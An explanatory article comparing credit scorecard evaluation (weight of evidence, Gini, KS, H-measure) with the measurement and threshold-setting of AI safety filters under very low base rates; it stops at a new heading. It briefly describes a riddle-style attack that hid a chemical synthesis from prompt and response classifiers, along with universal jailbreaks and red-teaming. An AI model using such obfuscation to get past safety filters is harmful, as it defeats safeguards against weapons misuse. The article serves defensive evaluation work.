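# What credit risk scorecard practice gets right and wrong for AI safety filters

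## What do a credit scorecard and an AI safety filter have in common?

A credit scorecard is a statistical model that turns facts about a borrower into a score representing the chance of default, meaning failure to repay as agreed. Lenders have used scorecards for decades to decide who gets a loan. An AI safety filter is a classifier that scores the harmfulness of an exchange, meaning a user's prompt and the AI model's response. When the score passes a set value, the filter flags or blocks the exchange, for instance because the response would help someone make a chemical weapon.

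A credit scorecard and an AI safety filter both make decisions in two stages. *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment* (Hand, 2004) describes scorecards as first combining the available information into a number, then comparing that number with a threshold, which lenders often call a cut-off. Only the side of the threshold matters for the decision, so an applicant who clears it by one point gets the same loan as one who clears it by a hundred. A high credit score means a safe borrower, but a high filter score usually means a dangerous exchange.

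Lenders have built routines around this simple arrangement for testing, monitoring and replacing their models. Companies that run safety filters need to do all three too. How much the lenders' routines can help them depends on the details of how the two systems work.

### Building a scorecard

A lender starts by deciding what counts as a bad borrower. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) write in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* that default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, though each bank's modelling team sets its own definition. The lender then collects records of what was known about past customers when they applied and what happened afterwards.

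In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The paper addresses a legal question, whether scorecards count as AI under the European AI Act, but it includes enough intermediate numbers for readers to follow the construction. It classes borrowers as bad if they fell 90 days or more behind on payments. Poretschkin used 70% of the records to build the scorecards and 30% to test them.

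The next step is to divide each attribute into groups, or bins. Monthly income, for example, starts with six bins of roughly equal size plus one for borrowers whose income is missing. Bins keep the model stable over time and make it easy to read. Good practice is for every bin to hold at least 5% of borrowers and contain both good and bad cases, and for risk to move in one direction as the attribute rises.

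Each bin then receives a weight of evidence (WoE), which compares how the good and the bad borrowers fall into it:

WoE = ln (share of all good borrowers in the bin ÷ share of all bad borrowers in the bin)

The building data contain 97,982 good borrowers and 7,018 bad ones. The top income bin, 9,900 a month and above, has 13,386 of the good (13.7%) and 613 of the bad (8.7%), so its WoE is ln(13.7 ÷ 8.7), or about 0.45. For incomes between 2,692 and 4,000, the WoE is −0.34. A WoE of zero would mean that being in the bin tells us nothing about repayment. The lowest income bin was slightly less risky than the one above it, which breaks the rule about direction. Poretschkin therefore moved the boundaries in the hand-built scorecard to 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000, after which the WoE climbs steadily from −0.33 to 0.46.

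A logistic regression combines the attributes. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of repaying is a weighted sum:

ln (odds of repaying) = b + w₁ × WoE₁ + w₂ × WoE₂ + …

The fitting procedure finds the values of b and the weights w that best match what past borrowers did. It sets the weights jointly because the attributes overlap. People who have been two months late have often been one month late as well, so simply adding the WoE values would count the same trouble twice.

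The last step converts the result into whole points. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) explains that scorecards historically gave each bin a number of points, so that anyone could add up a customer's score by hand. The builder chooses how many points double the odds of repayment. In the example in SAS's *Create a Scorecard with a Logistic Regression Model*, 600 points stand for odds of 30 to 1, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds. A score of 620 then means 60 to 1, and 580 means 15 to 1, which is a default chance of about 6%.

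Poretschkin also used 20 points to double the odds, with an offset of 600. The scorecard built by hand has six attributes:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Times 30–59 days late | none: 8; once: −14; twice or more: −29 |
| Times 60–89 days late | none: 3; once or more: −25 |
| Times 90 or more days late | none: 6; once or more: −35 |
| Share of credit limits in use | up to 10%: 26; to 30%: 16; to 60%: 0; to 90%: −15; above: −27 |
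| Monthly income | up to 3,000: −3; to 5,000: −2; to 7,000: 0; to 10,000: 2; above: 5; missing: 2 |
| Property loans | none: −3; one or two: 3; three: −1; four or more: −8 |

Suppose an applicant earns 6,000 a month, uses 20% of her credit limits, has one mortgage and has never paid late. She collects 0 + 16 + 3 + 8 + 3 + 6 = 36 points, which added to the offset makes 636. A second applicant is identical except that he has twice been a month late and uses 95% of his limits. He scores 556. The 80-point gap is four doublings of the odds, so his odds of repaying are one sixteenth of hers. If the lender's cut-off is 600, only she gets the loan.

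The lender then waits to see who defaults. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that if it takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, it should expect five defaults, and can count the actual number after 12 months. For scorecards that decide on new applications, the usual window is 12 to 18 months, according to Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a good-practice guide for British lenders. Lenders that want results sooner can track a milder event over a shorter time, such as two missed payments within six months. Because of the wait, Hand points out, every scorecard is already out of date on the day it goes into use. The lender also never learns whether the declined applicant would have repaid.

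Five tools help lenders to cope with this, and each has a narrow job:

- The Gini coefficient measures how well a scorecard ranks bad borrowers below good ones over the whole range of scores.
- The KS statistic, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures how far apart the scorecard puts the two groups at the threshold where it separates them best.
- Reject inference is a family of methods for guessing how declined applicants would have repaid, so that the lender can build a scorecard for everyone who applies.
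- The population stability index (PSI) measures how far today's distribution of scores has moved from the distribution at development, and it needs no outcomes, so lenders can compute it during the wait.
- Champion-challenger testing compares the model now making decisions (the champion) with a candidate to replace it.

### One exchange through a safety filter

The builders of a filter also begin by defining what is bad, but unlike lenders, they have no records of past customers to learn from. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but restricts content about purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote synthetic prompts and responses for each category,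 and the filter learned mostly from these.

Their system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The response classifier produced a new score at every token (a word or part of a word) and cut the response off once the score passed the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, found that attackers could get past both classifiers by making the response unintelligible without the prompt. One example is a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer reads like a fairy tale on its own, but the clues in the prompt show that it is about making hydrochloric acid. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which judges the response in light of the prompt.

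Suppose the threshold is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 (these scores are illustrative). The filter first gives the riddle alone a score of 0.3, so the model starts to answer. After each batch of tokens, the filter rescores the prompt together with the answer so far. The opening lines still score low. When the answer reaches the part about combining the two ingredients, the score rises to 0.85 and the filter stops the response. If the score had stayed below 0.8, the user would have received the whole answer.

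A block can still leave the user with a more limited service. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), when a smaller, automated classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that these checks run on every request and also cover files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can set off a block. Hand mentions that lenders can similarly restrict what existing customers who look risky can borrow.

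Some filters are even closer to a scorecard mathematically. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production includes a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The scorecard's logistic regression uses the same formula, but with different inputs. A scorecard uses a handful of named facts, so a bank employee can check that more late payments always lower the score. The probe uses a very large number of activations without labels such as "income", so an operator has no table of points to read and has to judge the filter mainly by its results. Sound measurement is therefore more important than it is in lending.

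### A day of traffic in one table

An illustrative filter scores 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 500 of the million, or 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured that rate for their production system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning they ran the filter on live traffic and recorded its scores without letting it act. We also assume, without a measurement to support it, that the filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

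| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Allowed | 10 | 999,490 | 999,500 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table, and it yields five rates:

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all exchanges that are harmful | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall | Share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
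| False positive rate | Share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags | 410 ÷ 999,900 = 0.041% |
| Precision | Share of flagged exchanges that are harmful | 90 ÷ 500 = 18% |
| Flag rate | Share of all exchanges that the filter flags | 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05% |

The operator can calculate only the flag rate from its logs. Engineers also call the flag rate the refusal rate when a flag means a block. To calculate the other four, someone has to know which exchanges were harmful. A filter that flagged 500 exchanges but caught only 10 of the harmful ones would have the same flag rate.

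Precision looks poor at 18%, since more than four in five flags fall on harmless exchanges. Yet the filter flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,400. Precision is low because only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains this effect with a disease that has the same base rate, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

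The operator can trade these rates against each other by moving the threshold or changing the definition of harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many of the flags would be false. Even so, more than 95% of sessions ran without a switch to a weaker model, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, and that the interventions had been a major complaint among developers.

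### Where the likeness ends

Defaults are common enough to count. Du Pisanie and colleagues write that default probabilities between 1% and 10% are commonplace, and in Poretschkin's data 6.7% of borrowers went bad. A million applicants with a 5% default rate would include 50,000 defaulters, compared with 100 harmful exchanges in the example above. A filter with the same recall and false positive rate as in that example would have a precision of 99% among these applicants. Harmful exchanges may well make up far less than 0.1% of traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. Those messages come from people in distress, not attackers, so the figures are only a guide to how rare a sensitive category can be. At such low rates, small labelling errors can greatly distort the measured rate. If reviewers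 of the million exchanges wrongly marked one harmless exchange in 10,000 as harmful, they would add about 100 false cases and double the apparent base rate.

Lenders also learn loan outcomes without having to judge them, because missed payments appear in their accounts. A harmful exchange leaves no such record, so the filter's operator must pay people, or run another model, to read exchanges and judge them. Someone reading exchanges at random would find one harmful case in every 10,000. The judgements are also uncertain. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The operator can get a label the same day, though, while a lender waits a year. The lender learns what happened with the people it accepted but not with those it declined. The operator has the opposite gap, because it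 can read all 500 flagged exchanges but knows very little about the 999,500 it let through.

Most borrowers do not study the model that scores them. Fair4All Finance attributes the decline of scorecards over time to shifts in the population, the economy, legislation and consumer behaviour. It does not list deliberate evasion, although lenders do meet fraud and run separate scorecards to detect it. People who want harmful answers from an AI model, however, have a strong incentive to experiment with its filter. Cunningham and colleagues write that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. They tested their own system by red-teaming, which means paying people to try to defeat it. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and some 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one serious vulnerability. That is a strong result, but an attacker can reuse a working method and share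 it with others. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A filter's 90% recall last month is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform next month, while a scorecard's record is usually a better guide.

Finally, a lender's loss on a loan is limited to roughly what it lent. The lender can estimate that loss in advance, spread it over thousands of loans and charge interest to cover it. The damage from the ten harmful exchanges that the example filter misses has no such limit. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help towards a weapon only if it answers most of the person's questions, reliably and in detail. They therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods of prompting that get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Ten misses in a row for one determined person could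 be a disaster, while ten spread over ten curious people may do no harm, but both cases look the same in the confusion table. Anthropic said it blocked nearly all biology at first because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", and it was willing to turn away a great many students and doctors to reduce that risk.

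## Do Gini and KS show whether a filter is good enough?

Lenders usually judge a scorecard by its Gini coefficient and often quote the KS statistic beside it. Both measure how well a model separates bad cases from good ones. The operator of a safety filter needs to know how many harmful exchanges the filter catches when it can flag only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Gini and KS don't measure this, so two filters can have the same Gini and KS while one catches ten times as many harmful exchanges as the other at that limit.

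### How the two measures work

Both measures come from the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. To draw the curve, the operator lowers the threshold step by step and plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. A useless filter flags harmful and harmless exchanges at the same rate, so its curve is a diagonal line. A perfect filter reaches 100% recall before it flags anything harmless.

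AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It runs from 0.5 for a useless filter to 1 for a perfect one. The Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. KS is the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, which is the maximum of recall minus the false positive rate across all thresholds.

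McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUC equals 1 minus the average share of harmless cases that score higher than a harmful one. A Gini of 0.98 means an AUC of 0.99, so on average 1% of harmless exchanges score higher than a harmful one. In the running example of a million exchanges a day, that is about 10,000 exchanges a day.

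To convert a Gini to a recall, we need to assume a shape for the score distributions. The simplest assumption is that harmless and harmful scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless scores and d′ for harmful scores. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

Take a random harmful score and subtract a random harmless one. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

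AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For KS, consider a threshold t. Recall is Φ(d′ − t) and the false positive rate is Φ(−t). Lowering t widens the gap between them for as long as it adds harmful exchanges faster, as a share of their group, than harmless ones. This stops where the two bell curves cross, halfway between the means, at t = d′/2. Therefore:

KS = Φ(d′/2) − Φ(−d′/2) = 2Φ(d′/2) − 1

When the means are 1.5 and 2 standard deviations apart, the formula gives KS values of 0.55 and 0.68, which match those in Hand's paper on good practice.

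### The same Gini can hide very different filters

Suppose the example filter has a Gini of 0.98. (This and the following calculations are illustrative.) Its AUC is then 0.99, which makes d′ equal to 3.29. The operator allows a false positive rate of 0.05%, or about 500 flagged harmless exchanges a day, which puts the threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The harmful mean is at the same point, so only half of the harmful exchanges score above the threshold. This gives a recall of 50%, and 50 harmful exchanges a day get through.

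Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a d′ of 4.57 and a Gini of about 0.9988. The difference between 0.98 and 0.9988 would look minor on a scorecard report, but here it cuts daily misses from 50 to 10.

The equal widths were only an assumption. If the harmful scores have a standard deviation of s, the formula becomes AUC = Φ(mean/√(1 + s²)), and we can adjust the mean to keep the Gini at 0.98. A small s describes harmful exchanges that all look moderately suspicious to the filter. With a large s, many are blatant and a few look innocent. The table shows the recall of three such filters:

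| False positive rate | Harmless flags a day | Recall, s = 0.5 | Recall, s = 1 | Recall, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 16% | 58% | 85% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 8% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 33% | 77% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the filters have similar recall. At 0.05%, their recall ranges from 8% to 83%. KS doesn't help distinguish them either, because it is 0.92 for both the filter with the lowest recall and the one with the highest.

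This matters less for lenders because their cut-offs fall further up the table. A lender that rejects a quarter of its applicants sets its cut-off where many applicants score, and models with the same Gini perform similarly there. A filter's threshold has to be in the extreme tail of the scores for harmless content, and the Gini provides very little information about that region.

### The price that KS puts on a miss

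KS measures performance only at the threshold where recall exceeds the false positive rate by the most, which is the wrong threshold for a filter. If harmful and harmless exchanges have score distributions of equal width and the Gini is 0.98, KS is 0.90, with recall at 95% and the false positive rate at 5%. An operator who used that threshold would flag about 50,000 harmless exchanges a day to catch 95 harmful ones.

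That could still be the right choice if misses were expensive enough. The average cost per exchange is:

cost of a miss × base rate × (1 − recall) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Minimising this is the same as maximising recall minus the false positive rate only when the two weights are equal, which happens when:

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

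For a lender with 5% bad borrowers, the ratio is 19. Losing the money on a bad loan may well cost about as much as losing the profit on 19 good ones, so the KS cut-off can be reasonable in lending. For the example filter, the ratio is 9,999. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) makes the same point about card fraud: with 1,000 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one, KS weights a missed fraud 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm.

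An operator worried about chemical weapons might accept 9,999 false alarms to avoid one miss, or many more. But the number implied by KS depends on the ratio of harmless users to attackers, not on the harm a miss would do. If the number of harmless users doubled and the number of attackers stayed the same, the implied number of false alarms per miss would double too, although a miss would be no more dangerous than before.

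### Credit scoring's own critics

Some of the sharpest criticism of these measures comes from credit scoring. Hand gives an example in which 10% of applicants are bad and the cut-off stays fixed. With the original scorecard, 4.72% of accepted borrowers are bad, and the Gini among accepted borrowers is 0.32. With a new scorecard, the bad rate rises to 5.25%, yet the Gini almost doubles to 0.63.

Per 1,000 applicants, the new scorecard accepts the same 622 good borrowers as before, but 34 bad ones instead of 31. The Gini rises because the accepted bad borrowers now cluster just above the cut-off, so they rank below most of the accepted good ones. This better ranking doesn't help the lender, which gives all of them a loan. The Gini is misleading here partly because it is measured only on accepted borrowers. Calculated over all applicants, it would fall from 0.52 to 0.47.

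Hand's example for KS doesn't depend on that restriction. Both groups' scores drift upwards while the cut-off stays fixed, and the good group moves further than the bad. KS rises from 0.55 to 0.68, but the share of bad customers who pass the cut-off also rises, from 31% to 50%. The same could happen to a filter that keeps its old threshold after an update to the underlying model, because KS measures the separation at the new best threshold while the filter still uses the old one.

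Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, went further and called AUC "fundamentally incoherent". His argument starts from costs. For any given ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, some threshold gives the lowest loss. Someone who doesn't know the ratio can average these lowest losses over many possible ratios, with more weight on the likelier ones. Hand showed that AUC amounts to such an average:

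average loss = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − AUC)

However, the weights that lead to this formula come from the model's own score distribution, so they change from model to model. Someone who compares a logistic regression with a decision tree by AUC may be unknowingly assuming that one kind of error is probably nine times as serious as the other when the regression makes it, but probably not when the tree does. How serious an error is depends on its consequences, not on which model made it. Hand likened the practice to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

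His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. It is 1 − L/Lmax, where L is the average loss and Lmax is the loss of a model that cannot tell the groups apart. By default the weights follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs. Hand built two small scorecards from the same bank data, and the one with the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) had the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). The differences are small, so the example shows only that the two measures can disagree.

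The H measure's default weights suit a filter badly because they centre on equal costs for misses and false alarms, which makes little sense when almost nothing is harmful. After hearing from a researcher whose bad cases made up 0.032% of the data, Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new default, Beta(base rate + 1, 2 − base rate). Its weights peak at the cost ratio that KS implies, but they spread widely around it. For a base rate of 0.01%, it still gives a quarter of its weight to cost ratios at which a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 2% to those at which a miss is worse than 99 false alarms. An operator who wanted to use H would have to supply its own range of costs, as Hand recommends anyway.

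Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) defend AUC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that its meaning as a ranking measure was never in dispute, and trace the incoherence to Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold for their costs, which they consider too optimistic. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and all cost ratios are equally likely, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises and the weights no longer depend on the model. They also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argue that H's Beta(2,2) weighting is no less arbitrary than equal weights.

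This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't make AUC useful for judging a deployed filter. If the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen exchange, the filter is equally likely to flag any share of the traffic, from almost none to almost all. Only one such threshold in 2,000 would keep the flag rate at or below 0.05%. So on the defenders' interpretation, nearly all of the AUC comes from thresholds that no operator would choose.

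The two camps agree more than their dispute suggests. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise choosing thresholds by a method that suits what is known about the model's future use, then comparing expected losses. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) repeats Hand's objection and proposes a version of accuracy that weights each kind of error by the loss it causes. In its example, 20% of cases are positive and a miss causes nine times the loss of a false alarm. A model that never flags anything has an accuracy of 80%, while one that catches three quarters of the positives has an accuracy of 65%. Weighted accuracy is about 30% for the first model and 71% for the second.

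### Deriving the Gini from a target

Lenders tend to check whether a Gini is normal for the product rather than whether it is high enough to meet their business plan. In *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) instead start from a business target and calculate the lowest Gini that could meet it. They work at Mcredit, a lender in Hanoi, and wrote the paper for a credit scoring conference at the University of Edinburgh.

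Suppose that 10% of applicants are bad, and the lender wants to approve 75% of them all with at most 4% bad among those approved. Of 1,000 applicants it approves 750, of whom no more than 30 may be bad. It therefore has to accept 720 of the 900 good applicants (80%) and at most 30 of the 100 bad ones (30%). With equal bell curves, the separation has to be:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37

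Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the curve. A d′ of 1.37 corresponds to a Gini of 0.666. Tran and Nguyen built a scorecard on a public set of 1,000 German loans and got a Gini of 0.602, below that threshold. Because the test set held only 300 loans, they also estimated the chance that the scorecard's true Gini meets the threshold, and put it at 15%. The same scorecard had an 86% chance of meeting a separate profit target, which required a Gini of only 0.536.

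The same method works for a filter, and it is more useful than asking whether a value of 0.98 sounds high. A target of 90% recall at a 0.05% false positive rate gives d′ = 1.28 + 3.29 = 4.57, which corresponds to the Gini of 0.9988 from earlier.

The calculation's weak point is the assumed shape of the score distributions. Tran and Nguyen repeated it with nine different shapes. The required Gini stayed between 0.650 and 0.675 for the approval target, but ranged from 0.415 to 0.560 for the profit target, because the most profitable cut-off lay further out in the tail, where the shapes differ most. A filter's threshold is much further out. The filter in the example needs a Gini of 0.991 if harmful scores have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.9996 if the standard deviation is 0.5. The allowed shortfall from a perfect Gini of 1 differs by a factor of about 20.

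Checking the shape of the score distribution doesn't solve this either. The German scores fitted a bell curve well, but the test set contained only 210 good borrowers, too few to show how the most extreme 1 in 2,000 would score. An operator with enough data to know the shape of the tail can measure recall directly and no longer needs the Gini.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The better measure is therefore recall at the false positive rate that the service can tolerate. The ROC curve includes this point, but it is hard to read on a chart with a linear axis. If the chart is 20 centimetres wide, all false positive rates below 0.05% fit into a tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold step the same width, so on an axis from 0.001% to 100%, the rates from 0.001% to 0.05% take up about a third of the chart.

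A filter with a higher AUC can catch fewer attacks when false positives must be rare. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for attacks in a language model's internal signals, using four older open models and twelve families of jailbreaks. The best average AUC was 0.962, for a detector called MTK on the model Llama-3. With its false positive rate limited to 1%, MTK caught 17% of the attacks. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would have caught about 57%. On the same model and at the same limit, a linear probe with a lower AUC of 0.938 caught 42%, more than any other internal detector in the study.

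One family of attacks on another model, Llama-2, behaved like the s = 0.5 column in the table. MTK's AUC on these attacks was 0.942, but its recall was only 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4%. Recall rose to 100% at a false positive rate of 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks had scored just below the first threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each family, since an average can hide a family that gets through almost every time. They also recommend measuring the false positive rate on realistic traffic. When they set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a tidy public set of instructions, the rate on real users' prompts was between 12% and 27%. That gap is a reason for caution about the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which gives average false positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for its safety probe. Those rates are the right order of magnitude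 for a production filter, but they come from five public datasets, which include maths and coding problems and the same set of instructions used to set MTK's threshold. The report's AUC comes from other data, so readers can't combine it with these rates to work out the probe's recall at a 0.04% false positive rate.

Most published tests use much higher false positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in prompts, reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that most real prompts are harmless. This is better than reporting AUC alone, but even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmless prompts flagged a day in the example. The choice of rate makes a large difference in the earlier table, where recall for the three filters ranges from 71% to 92% at a 1% false positive rate and from 8% to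 83% at 0.05%.

The main obstacle is the size of the test set. Tehabsim and colleagues checked false positive rates on 500 real prompts, which would produce an average of five flags at a rate of 1% but only 0.25 at 0.05%. With 100,000 harmless exchanges, an operator would expect 50 flags at 0.05%, give or take 14. Live traffic can easily supply that many exchanges, and because nearly all of it is harmless, its flag rate is an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate, even without any labelling. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a collection of exchanges known to be harmful. A thousand of them would be enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about two percentage points, though only for attacks like those in the collection.

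### Are precision-recall curves better?

Many researchers use the precision-recall curve when bad cases are rare. It plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarizes it in one number. The usual reason, given in *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial faults, is that precision leaves out the harmless cases the model correctly ignored, so a huge number of them can't inflate the result. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a safety filter to local language use, uses AUPRC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but that is a drawback for a filter in service, as it is with AUC.

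McDermott and colleagues argue that the usual reason for preferring AUPRC on unbalanced data is mistaken. AUC improves by the same amount whichever ranking error is corrected, while AUPRC improves more when the error is near the top of the ranking. Which metric is better depends on which errors matter, and rarity alone doesn't determine that. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for unbalanced data, 167 of them without citing any source.

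They advise using AUC when misses are the more serious error and AUPRC when false alarms are. A filter doesn't fit either case well. Misses are very serious, which favors AUC, but the advice assumes that someone who fears misses will set a low threshold. A filter can't do that because it would flag too many harmless exchanges. The errors that matter are therefore near the top of the score range, and in that respect AUPRC emphasizes the right region.

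Like precision, it also depends on the base rate, so a test set that is half harmful gives a far higher figure than the example's traffic would. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety filter, does better by recalculating precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but even 1% is 100 times the rate in the example.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. In their simulations, tuning a model for AUPRC helped the group with a 5% base rate and could worsen the ranking for the group with a 1% base rate. The proof assumes well-calibrated scores, and the results on real data were mixed where the groups' base rates were close. Still, a filter that covers both common hacking requests and very rare weapons requests seems exposed to the same effect, so a team that tuned it for AUPRC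 could improve its handling of hacking requests and neglect weapons requests.

### Where Gini still helps

Gini is still useful early on, when a team is comparing many candidate filters and hasn't set a false positive budget. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC at this stage because, without a known use, there is no reason to prefer correcting one error over another. AUC needs no threshold, doesn't change with the base rate and uses every test case, so it's steadier than recall on a small test set. When Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt MTK with 50 random seeds, the average AUC moved relatively little, while recall on one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% on one of the models.

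The Gini also helps explain a poor result. If recall is low but the Gini is high, the filter ranks attacks well overall and the missed ones score just below the threshold, so a slightly larger false positive budget may recover many of them. If the Gini is also low, moving the threshold will usually do little. One detector in the study had an AUC of 0.09 on a family of attacks, so it nearly always scored those attacks as safer than harmless prompts.

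But a low Gini shouldn't automatically rule out a candidate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a simple check that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Llama-2, its average AUC was 0.574, barely better than chance, compared with 0.935 for MTK. With a 1% budget, it still caught 17% of the attacks, compared with 12.5% for MTK, because it caught every attack in one family and missed most of the others. A team that screened candidates by Gini would have discarded it, although it could have covered a family that MTK missed completely at that budget.

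## How should the threshold be set when harmful requests are rare?

A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also turns away more harmless users. Lenders face the same trade-off and settle it by weighing the cost of each kind of mistake against the applicant's chance of default. The operator of a safety filter rarely has reliable estimates of either the damage each mistake does or the chance of harm. Rarity makes the problem worse because, at a given threshold, a larger share of the filter's flags are wrong when harmful requests are rare.

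### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a filter. The share of all exchanges that are harmful and flagged is the base rate times recall. The share that are harmless and flagged is the rest of the traffic times the false positive rate. Precision is the harmful part of that total:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

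The filter with a Gini of 0.98 from the previous section had a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 0.05%. In a million exchanges it would produce these flags:

| Base rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 475 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.1% |

The filter flags 50% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by 1,000. If those odds started at 1 to 19, as the odds of default might among loan applicants, a flag would raise them to about 53 to 1. If they start at 1 to 9,999, a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10.

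A published precision therefore means little without its base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue AI agents, reports that its best monitor has a recall of 95.4%, a false positive rate of 5.6% and a precision of about 60% "even at realistic base rates". It used a base rate of 8.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor's precision would be 0.17%, or about one correct alarm in 590.

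Computer security researchers faced this problem before AI companies did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, which together leave traces in 20 records. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share at 1 in 100,000 falls to 58%. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch half of the intrusions, and believed that frequent false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm. The traffic figures were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any system where real cases are this rare.

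Raising the threshold could bring the example filter's precision to 50%. Assuming equal bell curves, this would require a false positive rate of about 0.002% and would reduce recall to 21%. Each day, the filter would then raise 21 correct flags and 21 false ones, and miss 79 harmful exchanges.

How much precision matters depends on what a flag triggers. If flags go to a human reviewer or lead to account bans, Axelsson's argument applies in full. If a flag only blocks one answer, there is no reviewer to tire of false alarms, but 500 harmless users don't get their answer. An operator might well accept 9% precision for blocking an answer but should not ban anyone over a single flag.

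### The lender's rule and the refusal budget

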